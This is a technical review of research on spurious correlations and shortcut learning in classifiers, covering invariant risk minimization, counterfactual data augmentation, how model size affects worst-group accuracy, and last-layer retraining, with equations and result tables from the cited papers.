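Suppose a developer has 5,000 photographs of cows and camels in which the background indicates the right animal 80% of the time. With ten times as many photographs from the same places, the figure would still be 80%, and the best rule combining the background with other features would give the background the same weight. Photographs from a second country might not change the figure either, if farmers there also keep their cows on grass. The background loses its weight only if enough of the new photographs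 show cows on sand and camels on grass.

The path-multiplicity condition of John and colleagues concerns this last kind of diversity, because a feature counts as a path only while it predicts the training labels. The term "data diversity" is best kept for this kind, since a huge dataset collected from a hundred places can still lack it.

### Learning from several environments

Standard training merges all the data and discards the information about where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping that information by dividing the training data into environments, such as places, times or ways of collecting data, and looking for correlations that are the same in all of them. In the paper's example, 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another. Standard training on the merged data, in which about 85%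 of cows stand on green pasture, produces a model that uses the background. But the difference between the two countries is evidence that the background is spurious.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a network into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the method solves

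$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition on the right requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment. A representation that contains the background does not meet this condition. If the background predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, its best weight is about 1.4 in the first and 2.2 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both.

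In a numerical example by Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. The best weights for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and its predictions become useless if someone changes $X_2$ directly. IRM should rely on $X_1$ instead, because the best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments.

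The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice the researchers add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and the penalty measures how quickly scaling all the network's scores up or down would change the loss in one environment. It is zero when no such scaling would reduce the loss in any environment. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

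IRM needs environments that differ. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which correlations are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy useful differences by shuffling their data. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can also cause problems, because it can create new spurious correlations and break the stable ones.

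To test IRM on images, the researchers built Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a network that minimises its training error will rely more on colour than on shape. In the test pictures, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

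### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM can succeed. In their model, every feature follows a normal distribution around a mean that depends on the label. The means of the core features are the same in all environments, and those of the spurious features vary. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments and observes some mixture of the core features and $d_e$ spurious ones. If the mixture is linear, the predictor that uses all core features and no spurious ones is the best solution to the IRM problem if and only if

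$$E > d_e$$

For example, suppose two spurious features have means of 1 and 0.5 for the positive class in one environment, and 0.5 and 1 in another, with the same variance throughout. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the environments, but their sum has a mean of 1.5 in both, so IRM will treat the sum like a core feature. If a third environment is added where both means are 0.2, the sum has a mean of 0.4 there, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three environments.

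A combination of features can also be a path, and it can stay stable across environments even when every feature in it varies. In this model, each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the stable combinations, so the number of environments required grows with the number of spurious features. That number doesn't depend on how easy the features are to learn. This gives the path-multiplicity condition only limited support, because the result assumes unlimited data and a learner that always finds the best solution, and under those assumptions ease of learning can't matter.

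Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few training environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the invariant risk minimization (IRM) condition. If those features are predictive enough, it can also make fewer errors in the training environments than the ideal predictor.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalty is almost zero. In environments unlike those in training, it behaves like the empirical risk minimisation (ERM) solution, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor. The researchers conclude that IRM generalises in this case only if the training environments roughly cover all the possible ones, and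 that ERM should then do just as well.

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires many environments, but they report that two were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in such problems a spurious feature cannot look the same in even two environments.

### Zero variation defeats any amount of data

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, put a number on diversity. Their inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core directions and $d-k$ are spurious ones. For a spurious feature $j$, let $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ be its average value in environment $e$ among examples whose core features equal $x$. The separation between environments is

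$$\gamma = \left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\big(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(x) - \min_e \mu_{e,j}(x)\big)^2\Big]\right)^{1/2}$$

where the expectation averages over the core features. For pictures of similar birds, one would compare the amount of water behind them in the environment where it is greatest and the one where it is least, do the same for every other spurious feature, and take the largest gap.

The main results concern a model in which the label depends only on the core features, and the spurious features in environment $e$ are the label times a vector $\mu^{(e)}$, plus noise. If this vector is the same in all environments, comparing them cannot show which directions are core, however much data there is. The inputs and labels then have the same joint distribution everywhere, so each set of directions predicts the label as well in one environment as in another and passes the test for invariance.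 A developer who knows something about birds could still tell the bird from the background.

A large $\gamma$ does not guarantee success either, because it records only the feature with the widest gap. If the backgrounds vary a great deal and a photographer's signature never does, $\gamma$ is large and the signature remains a perfectly good path. Zhou and colleagues therefore also look at the directions in which the environments differ, collected in the matrix

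$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ has rank $d-k$, every spurious direction changes between some pair of environments, and apart from rare coincidences only the core directions pass the test. With $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments the rank is at most $|\mathcal{E}|-1$, so rank $d-k$ requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues have the same threshold, since their condition $E > d_e$ requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features.

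In most of Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments, $d$ is 20 and $k$ is 4, which leaves 16 spurious directions. The rank condition therefore requires 17 environments. The experiments used four, which limits the rank to three, yet the best runs identified every core feature, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

The likely reason is that the experiments posed an easier problem. Each core feature was a separate input, and the task was to pick the right four out of 20, which leaves 4,845 possible choices. In the theory, the core directions can be any of infinitely many combinations of inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is necessary because their learner can also form any weighted sum, including sums that stay the same while their parts vary. A learner that can only accept or reject single features needs far less diversity. The number of environments a dataset needs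 thus depends on which combinations the models trained on it can compute.

### Variation against quantity

Limited data make the problem harder. Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of examples per environment,

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k(d-k)$ counts the numbers needed to specify the core directions. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every method makes a large error on some problem of this kind. With more than twice $n^*$, the best method's squared error shrinks in proportion to $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$. Doubling the separation between environments is therefore worth four times as many examples.

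In the experiments, the researchers changed one property of the synthetic data at a time and measured what share of the selected features were core features:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

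Picking four of the 20 features at random would score 0.20 on average, so at the lowest separation the method did no better than chance. The rise from there to a perfect score is strong evidence that variation matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than quantity. The runs with more data started at 0.70, so they could gain at most 0.30. They also used only ten times as many examples, while by the formula, raising $\gamma$ sixfold has the same effect as using 36 times as many. Strictly, the formula does not apply to four environments, because it assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank.

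In a more direct comparison, on coloured digits, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 54% with 2,000 pictures and no difference between environments, and 69% with 1,000 pictures and a separation of 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues also trained image classifiers at low and high diversity. Besides ERM and IRM, they used group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group. Worst-group accuracy rose in every case:

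| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Coloured digits | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, the researchers varied "diversity" by lowering a bias shared by all environments from 0.9 to zero. As expected, networks use the background less at zero, because it no longer predicts the label. These experiments do not test whether differences between environments reduce shortcut use while the correlation persists.

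The coloured digits have a similar problem. At high diversity, the share of pictures in which colour contradicts the label differs by 0.8 between environments. If there are two environments of equal size, colour matches the label in 40 to 60% of the merged data, which explains why even ERM improved. At low diversity the environments are identical, so IRM has no differences to use, yet it beat ERM by seven points. Its penalty may help in some other way, perhaps by keeping the network from becoming too confident.

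More diverse data also made the choice of method less important. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 11 points better than ERM at low diversity but only three points better at high diversity.

More data also raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 62% with 1,000 pictures to 74% with 5,000 and 79% with 10,000 or more. The prediction that more pictures with the old correlations should not help is therefore too strong. It follows from the calculation with weak cues, which assumes that the learner already knows every probability and that the bird's shape is sometimes misleading. A real network learns to recognise the bird better from more pictures. A larger sample with the same proportions also contains more exceptions to the shortcut, and according to Puli and colleagues, a network can rely on a shortcut only while it can easily memorise the exceptions.

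### A core feature that is hard to find

Even plenty of data from well-chosen environments may not be enough in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, with as few as two environments, in which the core direction is the only one that is both stable and predictive. A program that tries every candidate can find it from a moderate number of examples, but this takes exponential time. Any fast program that found it from the same data would also solve a problem that the researchers assume is intractable.

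The assumption resembles a well-known conjecture about the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Zhou and colleagues note that their assumption does not follow from that conjecture and that their result concerns deliberately constructed worst cases. A milder gap appeared in their simulations, where the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

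The difficulty in this construction is finding the core feature among many useless ones, which would be just as hard without the spurious input. There is only one spurious input, and its changing correlation with the label makes it easy to identify. This fits the view that ease of learning matters, since a network can be unable to find the core feature even when the data completely rule out the shortcut.

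### When a new source adds a path

Merging datasets is the usual way to make training data more varied. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on chest X-rays from four collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, so the added data came from a hospital in the test set. Adding it still reduced worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever combination of hospital and diagnosis the network classified worst, in 47 of 108 cases.

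Merging the datasets turns the hospital into a cue for pneumonia that neither dataset contains on its own. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in the NIH collection, so in a mixture of the two, the odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH one. The hospital also became a cue in the mixed X-rays of Zech and colleagues.

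Compton and colleagues looked for signs that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut for diagnosing disease. A network that does this should improve on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients from the other hospital, and get worse on everyone else. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. When they removed images of healthy patients until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data, 45 of the 47 networks improved, but only 33 of those 45 then beat the network trained on one hospital. Removing healthy patients also makes the disease more common overall, which makes a network more likely to diagnose it, so reduced reliance on the hospital may not explain all of the improvement.

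The researchers also repeated the comparison with the merged data cut down to the size of the original dataset. Accuracy then fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit of merging had come from having more examples. They suggest that the rest came from the variety of the new images and their similarity to the test images.

How easily a network can recognise the disease also seems to matter. Pneumonia and enlarged hearts are both much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital is a useful cue for both. Adding training data from another hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Enlarged hearts are easier to recognise, with a median worst-group accuracy of 36% compared with 16% for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital when the disease is easier to see, though they mention other possible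 reasons, such as differences in how the hospitals assign labels.

The problem is more extreme in robotics. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of over a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Each laboratory's data cover a narrow range of scenes and tasks and overlap little with other laboratories' data, which the researchers call fragmentation. Three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but all three picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the data.

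Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera angle, is tied to a relevant one, such as the object to be moved, across two sub-datasets with nothing in common. On a scale from zero to one, the strength is $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ measures the variety within the sub-datasets in bits. It is one when each sub-dataset has a single angle and a single object, and one third when each has four equally common angles and four equally common objects.

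Adding variety can also increase shortcut use. When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task an angle of its own, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. In an experiment with a real robot arm, they instead filmed a third object from both of the existing angles. The success rate on new combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared. The results depended on which combinations of angle and object the data contained.

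### Text with the answer reversed

A text classifier can rely on thousands of words, too many to collect an environment for each. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) dealt with many words at once by asking crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. In the original reviews, "horror" is associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Since the workers had no reason to change these words, each appears equally often with both verdicts in the paired reviews. A single edit does this for every word it leaves unchanged, so nobody needs to know in advance which words are spurious.

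The experiments also separate variation from quantity:

| Training reviews | Linear classifier, original reviews | Linear classifier, rewritten reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

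Training on eleven times as many original reviews improved the linear classifier's results on rewritten reviews by ten points, while adding 1,700 rewritten reviews to the originals improved them by 36. BERT had much less to gain, perhaps because of its pretraining. The same group of workers wrote the rewritten reviews used for training and testing, which favors the combined data. But the combined data also improved results on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts in nearly every comparison, by about four to five points for BERT.

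Kaushik and colleagues applied the same idea to language inference and found that the hypothesis alone became much less useful for predicting the label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 60% of the time after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44% of the time after training on 8,300 pairs that mixed original and rewritten ones. Always giving the most common label would have been right 35% of the time.

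Rewriting may leave traces that a classifier can detect. BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These traces alone do not predict whether a review is positive or negative, because the workers rewrote reviews in both directions, but they do when combined with other words. If "horror" indicates a negative review among the originals, it indicates a positive one among the rewritten reviews, so a classifier that detects rewriting could still use the word as a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues recognised this risk, but the results on other kinds of reviews suggest that their classifiers learned something more useful.

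For language inference, adding rewritten pairs did not improve results on new data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on those 8,300 pairs and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The two versions did about equally well on MultiNLI. The rewritten data hurt performance on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it contains a negation, which is a familiar cue for contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rewriting had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The data with rewritten pairs also contained only about 70% as many different short word sequences as the ordinary data, since small edits repeat most of the text.

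Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how counterfactual edits can lead a model to ignore useful features. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The verb now predicts the label, but the unchanged words don't, including "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. A model trained on such pairs learns to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, because the edits have decoupled a core feature from the label along with the spurious ones.

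In a linear model where the core and spurious features are equally informative, Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. This happens, for example, if the edited features carry less than half of the core signal. They then sorted the rewritten SNLI pairs by the kind of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed negations |
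|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow kind of edit improved performance on that kind but worsened it on the others. Training on replaced phrases worked better across all kinds, probably because this broad category includes many of the other changes. The effects were weaker on a question-answering dataset, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other kind of edit. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of SNLI data fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. They also report that the crowd workers' edits had strengthened two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings.

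One response is to make larger and freer edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews so that each new version resembled the original but could differ in much of its wording. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on edits written by people. However, looser edits leave fewer words unchanged, and the unchanged words are the ones that lose their correlation with the label.

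## Do more expressive models rely more on shortcuts?

The path-multiplicity condition predicts that more expressive models rely more on shortcuts, because they can compute more paths to the label. But they may also be able to compute an intended rule that a simpler model cannot. In the XOR model, for instance, a linear classifier can use the shortcut but not the signal, because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the first two numbers separates equal pairs from unequal ones.

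The earlier example with weak cues shows how these two effects could combine. The bird's shape was right 95% of the time and each spurious cue 80%. Suppose that small models can extract only a few cues, and that larger ones can extract more cues and, at some size, the shape:

| What the model can extract | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy once cues are uninformative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
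| 1 cue | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 5 cues | 94.2% | 50.0% | 44.2 points |
| 5 cues and the shape | 98.0% | 78.1% | 19.9 points |
| 11 cues and the shape | 99.6% | 70.3% | 29.3 points |

The loss rises with the number of cues, drops when the model becomes able to extract the shape, and then rises again. If the shape is the hardest feature to extract, the loss rises and then falls, and if it is easy to extract, the loss rises throughout. An experiment that covers a narrow range of model sizes could therefore find either a rising or a falling loss. If ease of learning instead determines which features a model uses, shortcut use should fall only where increasing model size makes the core feature easier to learn.

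Large models can also memorise. A network with enough parameters can learn the label of a single training picture from details that no other picture shares. These details also help it predict the training labels, but they are useless for new pictures.

### When size hurts

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested what happens when a model becomes overparameterised, which means that it grows well beyond the size at which it can fit every training example. They did not use standard training for their main experiments. They minimised a reweighted loss,

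$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_{g_i}$ is the share of the training data that belongs to the same group as example $i$. All groups then have the same total weight. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land, so a rule that relies on the background no longer has a low loss.

On CelebA, the researchers trained ten-layer convolutional networks to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, and varied the network's width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and computed up to 10,000 random nonlinear combinations of its outputs. They trained only a logistic classifier on these combinations, so model size was the number of combinations.

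| Dataset | Best model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

As the models got larger, average test error fell on both datasets, but worst-group error rose. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training picture in those groups correctly.

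With ordinary ERM, however, worst-group error was high at every model size, staying above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Increasing model size therefore cancelled the benefit of reweighting, which had worked well for small models, but did not make ERM worse.

### Fitting the majority, memorising the exceptions

For example, suppose that in 1,000 training pictures of birds, the background matches the label 95% of the time and the bird's shape matches it 80% of the time, because many of the views are poor. Each feature has the value $+1$ or $-1$, and their errors are independent.

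A small model can use only these two features. Under ERM it follows the background, because the log odds of the background being right (2.94) exceed those of the shape (1.39). Its worst-group accuracy is zero. After reweighting, the background matches the label in half of the data, so the model doesn't use it and is right 80% of the time in every group.

Now give each picture a unique detail, which is 1 in that picture and 0 in all others. The model can fit every label, so it can push every loss towards zero, and multiplying the losses by constants no longer affects where training ends up. As in the analysis by Puli and colleagues, gradient descent approaches the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the model gives the background a weight of 1, the 50 exceptions have a score of $-1$ where they need $+1$. Correcting each of them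 takes a weight of 2 on its unique detail, which adds 4 to the sum:

$$1 + 50 \times 4 = 201 \quad\text{}, \qquad 1 + 200 \times 4 = 801 \quad\text{(shape)}$$

A model that relies on the shape must memorise 200 exceptions, so relying on the background takes much less memorisation. The learned solution mixes the two, with weights of about 0.81 on the background and 0.16 on the shape. A new picture has none of the memorised details, so the prediction follows the background whenever the two features disagree. Worst-group accuracy is zero again, despite the reweighting.

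In this example, increasing model size should do no harm if the background matched the label only 70% of the time. The background would then have 300 exceptions, and a model would have less to memorize if it used the shape. The same would be true if the shape were right 99% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed both conditions in simulations with 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy core inputs and 100 spurious ones. When the majority groups made up 90% of the data and the noise variance of the core inputs was 100 times that of the spurious inputs, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size, when the core inputs were sufficiently less noisy than the spurious ones, or when they replaced the spurious signal with noise.

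Sagawa and colleagues proved that more expressive models can rely more on shortcuts in the case of linear classifiers with many extra noise inputs. If exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples and the spurious feature is nearly free of noise, a large enough classifier gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. Without the noise inputs, a reweighted classifier can stay below a quarter. They note that their proof assumes the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. But Puli and colleagues showed that a model can favor the shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

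Other theoretical work suggests that the problem comes from fitting every example. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that, even in a very simple setting, no rule that fits all the training data with some margin can satisfy the kind of invariance that methods such as IRM aim for, although a rule that leaves some examples unfitted can.

The simplest remedy is to discard data. Sagawa and colleagues removed pictures at random until all groups were as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. In the example, 100 pictures would remain, with 50 exceptions to the background rule and about 20 to the shape rule, so a model that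 relied on the shape would now have fewer pictures to memorise. Whether expressivity does harm therefore depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label in the training data.

### Larger models under standard training

Most developers have no group labels, so they cannot reweight training examples by group. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore studied model size under plain ERM in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of BERT and several families of image networks, and trained each model until it fitted nearly all the training data. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI with negation as the spurious feature, CelebA hair colour, and a second CelebA task in which earrings are a spurious cue for lipstick.

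Increasing model size did not hurt worst-group accuracy in any of these experiments. It made no difference for networks trained from random weights. It helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but made no difference on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

This contradicts Sagawa and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also found little effect of size under ERM. A small model trained by ERM already relies on the shortcut, so a larger one has little room to do worse. Pham and colleagues also repeated the Waterbirds experiment with random combinations, this time under ERM. Worst-group error fell as they added combinations, then levelled off at around 50%.

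Larger pretrained networks probably benefit from the better features they have learned from other images, rather than from the additional parameters themselves, because size made no difference to networks that started from random weights.

Regularisation also matters. Weight decay, or $L_2$ regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit greatly improved large reweighted models. With this penalty, a small model was still the best on CelebA, but larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. The penalty did not improve models trained by ERM. In the example above, it would stop the model from memorising the exceptions, which only helps if the loss gives those exceptions a large weight.

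### Nonlinearity and parameter count

Regularisation can also cause models to use shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed models that predict a number from a core feature, which alone determines the predictable part of that number, and a spurious feature correlated with the core one. Linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no penalty learns no spurious correlation on average, because the spurious feature adds no information beyond the core one. A penalty on the weights spreads the weight over both features, so the model also uses the spurious one.

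Two features are enough to see the effect. Suppose both have variance 1 and a correlation of $\alpha$. With an effective penalty of $\tau$, the weights become

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this gives:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Ratio of spurious to core |
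|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

Bombari and Mondelli measure shortcut use by the covariance between the true value and the model's output after they replace the core feature with an unrelated one. As the penalty increases, this covariance rises and then falls, like the values in the third column. It falls only because a heavy penalty shrinks all outputs. The spurious feature's weight keeps growing relative to the core feature's, and a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would depend on that ratio.

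They then show that a wide model built from random nonlinear features behaves like penalised linear regression, even if its developers apply no penalty. With $d$ core inputs and as many spurious ones, $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, a penalty of $\lambda$ on the wide model is equivalent to a penalty on the linear one of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

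where $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde{\mu}$ the nonlinear part. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero. It does not contain $p$, so once a model is very wide, further width should make almost no difference. That fits the flat results of Pham and colleagues for networks trained from random weights. More nonlinearity, by contrast, raises the first term. In simulations with 2,000 examples, a model with a common activation function (tanh) picked up the spurious correlation without any penalty, and one with a nearly linear function hardly did.

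So parameter count and nonlinearity, which both make a model more expressive, can have different effects. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that one nonlinear layer was enough to bias a network towards the more available feature. However, Bombari and Mondelli's result applies only when $p$ is much larger than $n$, so it does not cover the transition from small to large models. Their model also uses fixed random features, so it cannot learn better ones as it grows.

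### Features that a network learns but does not use

A network can fail on birds in unusual places because it never learned what the birds look like, or because it learned this but gives it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR), which can tell these two causes apart. After training a network by ERM as usual, DFR discards the last layer, freezes the rest, and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so if worst-group accuracy rises, those features already contained the necessary information.

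It rose on all four datasets they used, the last of which consists of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | After retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Mention of groups such as Muslims or women | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

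Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected when a model stops using a feature that helps on most examples.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about large models. Besides retraining the last layer, they tried keeping the network unchanged and using a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious feature. They could do this because the spurious feature shifted the scores of whole groups by a consistent amount. In the example with 1,000 pictures, this means subtracting 0.81 from the score of every picture with water and adding 0.81 to the score of every picture with land. The small weight on the shape would then determine the label, and the classifier would be right 80%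 of the time in every group. This method requires knowing the background of each new picture.

Menon and colleagues found that, after such corrections, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. A larger model can therefore learn better features and still make worse decisions. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the harm must have arisen in the last layer, because they trained only that layer.

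*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 78 image models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, with different designs and pretraining. On Waterbirds, many of the models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20%, largely regardless of their average accuracy. After the researchers retrained the last layers, worst-group accuracy increased almost linearly with average accuracy across models. Accuracy under changed conditions often rises with ordinary accuracy, though *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break this link.

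The same method helps to explain the effects of regularisation. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Strong weight decay had apparently reduced the last layer's reliance on the shortcut without improving the features beneath it. Group DRO worked in a similar way. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM, but after retraining Group DRO reached 90.0% and ERM 91.1%.

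### Limits of last-layer retraining

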